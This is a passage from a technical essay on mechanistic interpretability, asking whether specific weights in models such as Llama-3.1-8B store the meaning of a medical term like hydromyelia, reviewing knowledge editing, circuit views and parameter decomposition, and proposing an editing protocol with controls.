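Dai and colleagues thought that a few neurons could hold a fact, and ROME treats one MLP matrix as a memory to which new entries can be added. The best argument for this view is that small, targeted edits alter individual facts, often with little effect on others. The argument is weakened by the possibility that an edit overrides knowledge stored elsewhere. The view could still be true, since an edit could also work by changing the component that stores the fact.

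A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them. The meaning of a term may depend on a circuit without being in any one part. Chang and colleagues' removals fit this view, as does the self-repair that Llama and other models show under ablation. But the view can explain almost any failure to find a location, so to test it, researchers have to name the circuit in advance and predict that changing all its parts together will have an effect that changing each one separately does not.

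Niu and colleagues go further and say that MLP blocks don't store knowledge at all, only "token expression patterns", which the rest of the network uses in producing an answer. This could be true of *hydromyelia*, for example. A model might have no association for the whole word and work out its meaning from *hydro-* and *myel-*. There would then be no weights to edit for this term alone, and any change that moved its meaning away from the spinal cord would affect *myelitis* too. Saying that the model stores the meaning of *hydromyelia* would be as odd as saying that a calculator stores the answer to 317 × 48.

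Some terms may depend on more specialized weights than others. The name of a disease called after its discoverer has no informative parts, so a model has to learn what it means. Such a name could plausibly depend on a few weights that matter for little else, while the clinical sense of *tears* could depend on weights that resolve many ambiguous words.

Several different explanations can also fit the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose that either of two MLP blocks, A and B, can supply the spinal-cord association. Removing either block alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. These results are equally consistent with A storing the meaning and B being a backup, with the reverse, and with both storing it.

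Inside an attention head, this can be shown exactly. The head multiplies its weighted mix of vectors by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O. For any invertible matrix R,

O × V = (O × R⁻¹) × (R × V)

so one can replace O with O × R⁻¹ and V with R × V, and the head will behave identically on every possible text. If someone asks whether the value matrix or the output matrix holds an association, no experiment on behaviour can decide. The pair is the smallest unit to which the question applies.

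One reply is that this only rules out questions that were too fine-grained to begin with. Another is to require more of an explanation than fitting the behaviour, for instance that it be simple and still hold under many different interventions on the model.

### Looking for parts in the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition makes such demands explicit. It doesn't assume that heads and MLP blocks are the right parts. Instead it tries to split the weights into pieces, each of which does one job. For a single matrix,

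W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The pieces have the same form as in singular value decomposition, and Δ is the remainder. But there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and they are determined by their effect on the model's final output.

Braun and colleagues proposed the first version in 2025. It was expensive and sensitive to its settings, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with one that could handle slightly larger models, though still small ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied the approach to a complete language model for the first time. They wanted pieces with these properties:

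- together with Δ, they add up to the original weights
- the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input
- removing the others, in any combination and to any degree, hardly changes the output
- each piece is as simple as possible

To find out which pieces the model needs, they train a second network that gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply each piece by a number m, where

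g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with g = 1 must keep its normal strength, while a piece with g = 0 can be set to any strength from zero to normal. Training penalises the decomposition if these changes alter the output. There are too many combinations of strengths to test them all, so the method tests random ones and searches for those that change the output most.

The test has to cover removing any combination of pieces, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 1.0 to a logit and another subtracts 1.0. Removing both changes nothing, so under a weaker test that only removes them together, both would count as unnecessary, even though removing just one changes the output. This is probably common in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring layers partly cancel each other.

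The model had four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 active at each token. Many of them responded to recognisable kinds of text. In the attention layers, a piece typically extended over several heads, so a single head like L17H24 may not always be the right unit. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing pieces by hand. This comes closer to testing storage than ranking components does, because they could say beforehand what the weights did.

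The pieces still describe the model imperfectly. Removing only Δ raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the divergence from the original output rose from 0.8 to 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to the longer search, but that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

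The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of several explanations, because its answer depends on what counts as simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their choice is the best one. They add that asking whether the pieces match a realistic network's true underlying mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist.

Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many weights as their model, which may well be too small to have learned a word like *hydromyelia*. If the method scales, the ideal finding would be a component that Llama needs only when the term appears and whose output adds the association with the spinal cord. A component that Llama needs on every JU item would more likely help select a letter.

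### A protocol for *hydromyelia*

Until then, a careful edit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is probably the most practical test. It could go as follows.

1. **Check that the model knows the term.** Ask for a written definition in several phrasings, and give it JU items with the options in different orders. Continue only if it is nearly always right.
2. **Name the location in advance.** Trace the term on a few prompts and write down which MLP block the results point to, say layer 5. Don't use these prompts again.
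3. **Edit every MLP block, one at a time.** Fit an edit of the form d kᵀ that changes the meaning to a widening of the bile duct, using two phrasings. There are only 32 blocks, so the other 31 can all serve as controls. Make the same kind of edit to the output matrices of L17H24 and L26H3.
4. **Test other uses of the term.** Ask for definitions in new phrasings, which organ the condition affects, who treats it and which scan would show it. Include JU items and short case notes. Record reversed questions separately, because models often fail them even for facts they learned normally.
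5. **Test related terms.** *Hydrocephalus* and *hydronephrosis* share the first part of the word, and *myelitis* and *syringomyelia* share the second. Add some unrelated medical terms and a sample of ordinary text.
6. **Repeat the procedure** for perhaps 30 other terms, including some that tracing places in different blocks.

All edits should have the same maximum size, small enough that an average edit only partly succeeds. Otherwise nearly every block will work, as in GPT-J, and the comparison will be uninformative. For each edit, compute

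edit score = share of other uses that follow the new meaning − share of related-term answers that change

Some layers are easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. A high score at layer 5 is therefore not enough, and one should also compute

location advantage = edit score for *hydromyelia* at layer 5 − average edit score at layer 5 for terms that tracing places elsewhere

If *hydromyelia* scores 0.85 and the other terms average 0.80, layer 5 is easy to edit in general. If the others average 0.40, tracing has found something specific to *hydromyelia*.

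A second edit can help to rule out overriding. Instead of letting an optimiser choose d, set it so that the block's output for *hydromyelia* becomes its average output for other medical terms:

d = average output − output for *hydromyelia*

with k scaled so that it gives exactly 1 for the term's activations. This edit removes what the block adds for the term and puts no new answer in its place. If the block stores the meaning and nothing else does, the model should lose it. The block might still only be passing on an association that was already in its input, so one should also train a probe on other terms to predict the affected organ, and check whether it finds the spinal cord after the block but not before.

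| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The new meaning appears in most uses, related terms don't change, the location advantage is large, and the neutral edit removes the old meaning | The block stores the meaning, if the probe finds it only after the block |
| Many blocks work about equally well, and the neutral edit has little effect | The edits override a meaning that the model holds elsewhere, or in several places |
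| Only phrasings close to the two used for fitting change | The edit changed a pattern of wording |
| *Myelitis* and *syringomyelia* change too | The weights concern a shared part of the words, and the model may work out the meaning from the parts |
| The chosen letter changes for many terms, but written definitions don't | The component selects answers, as one would expect of L17H24 |
| No single block works, but a set of blocks named in advance does | The meaning depends on the set |

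A negative result, such as failing to find where *hydromyelia* is stored, is informative only if the protocol can detect storage when it exists. One could check this by inventing a term, training its definition into a small, randomly chosen part of one block, and asking a colleague who doesn't know which block was chosen to find it with the protocol.
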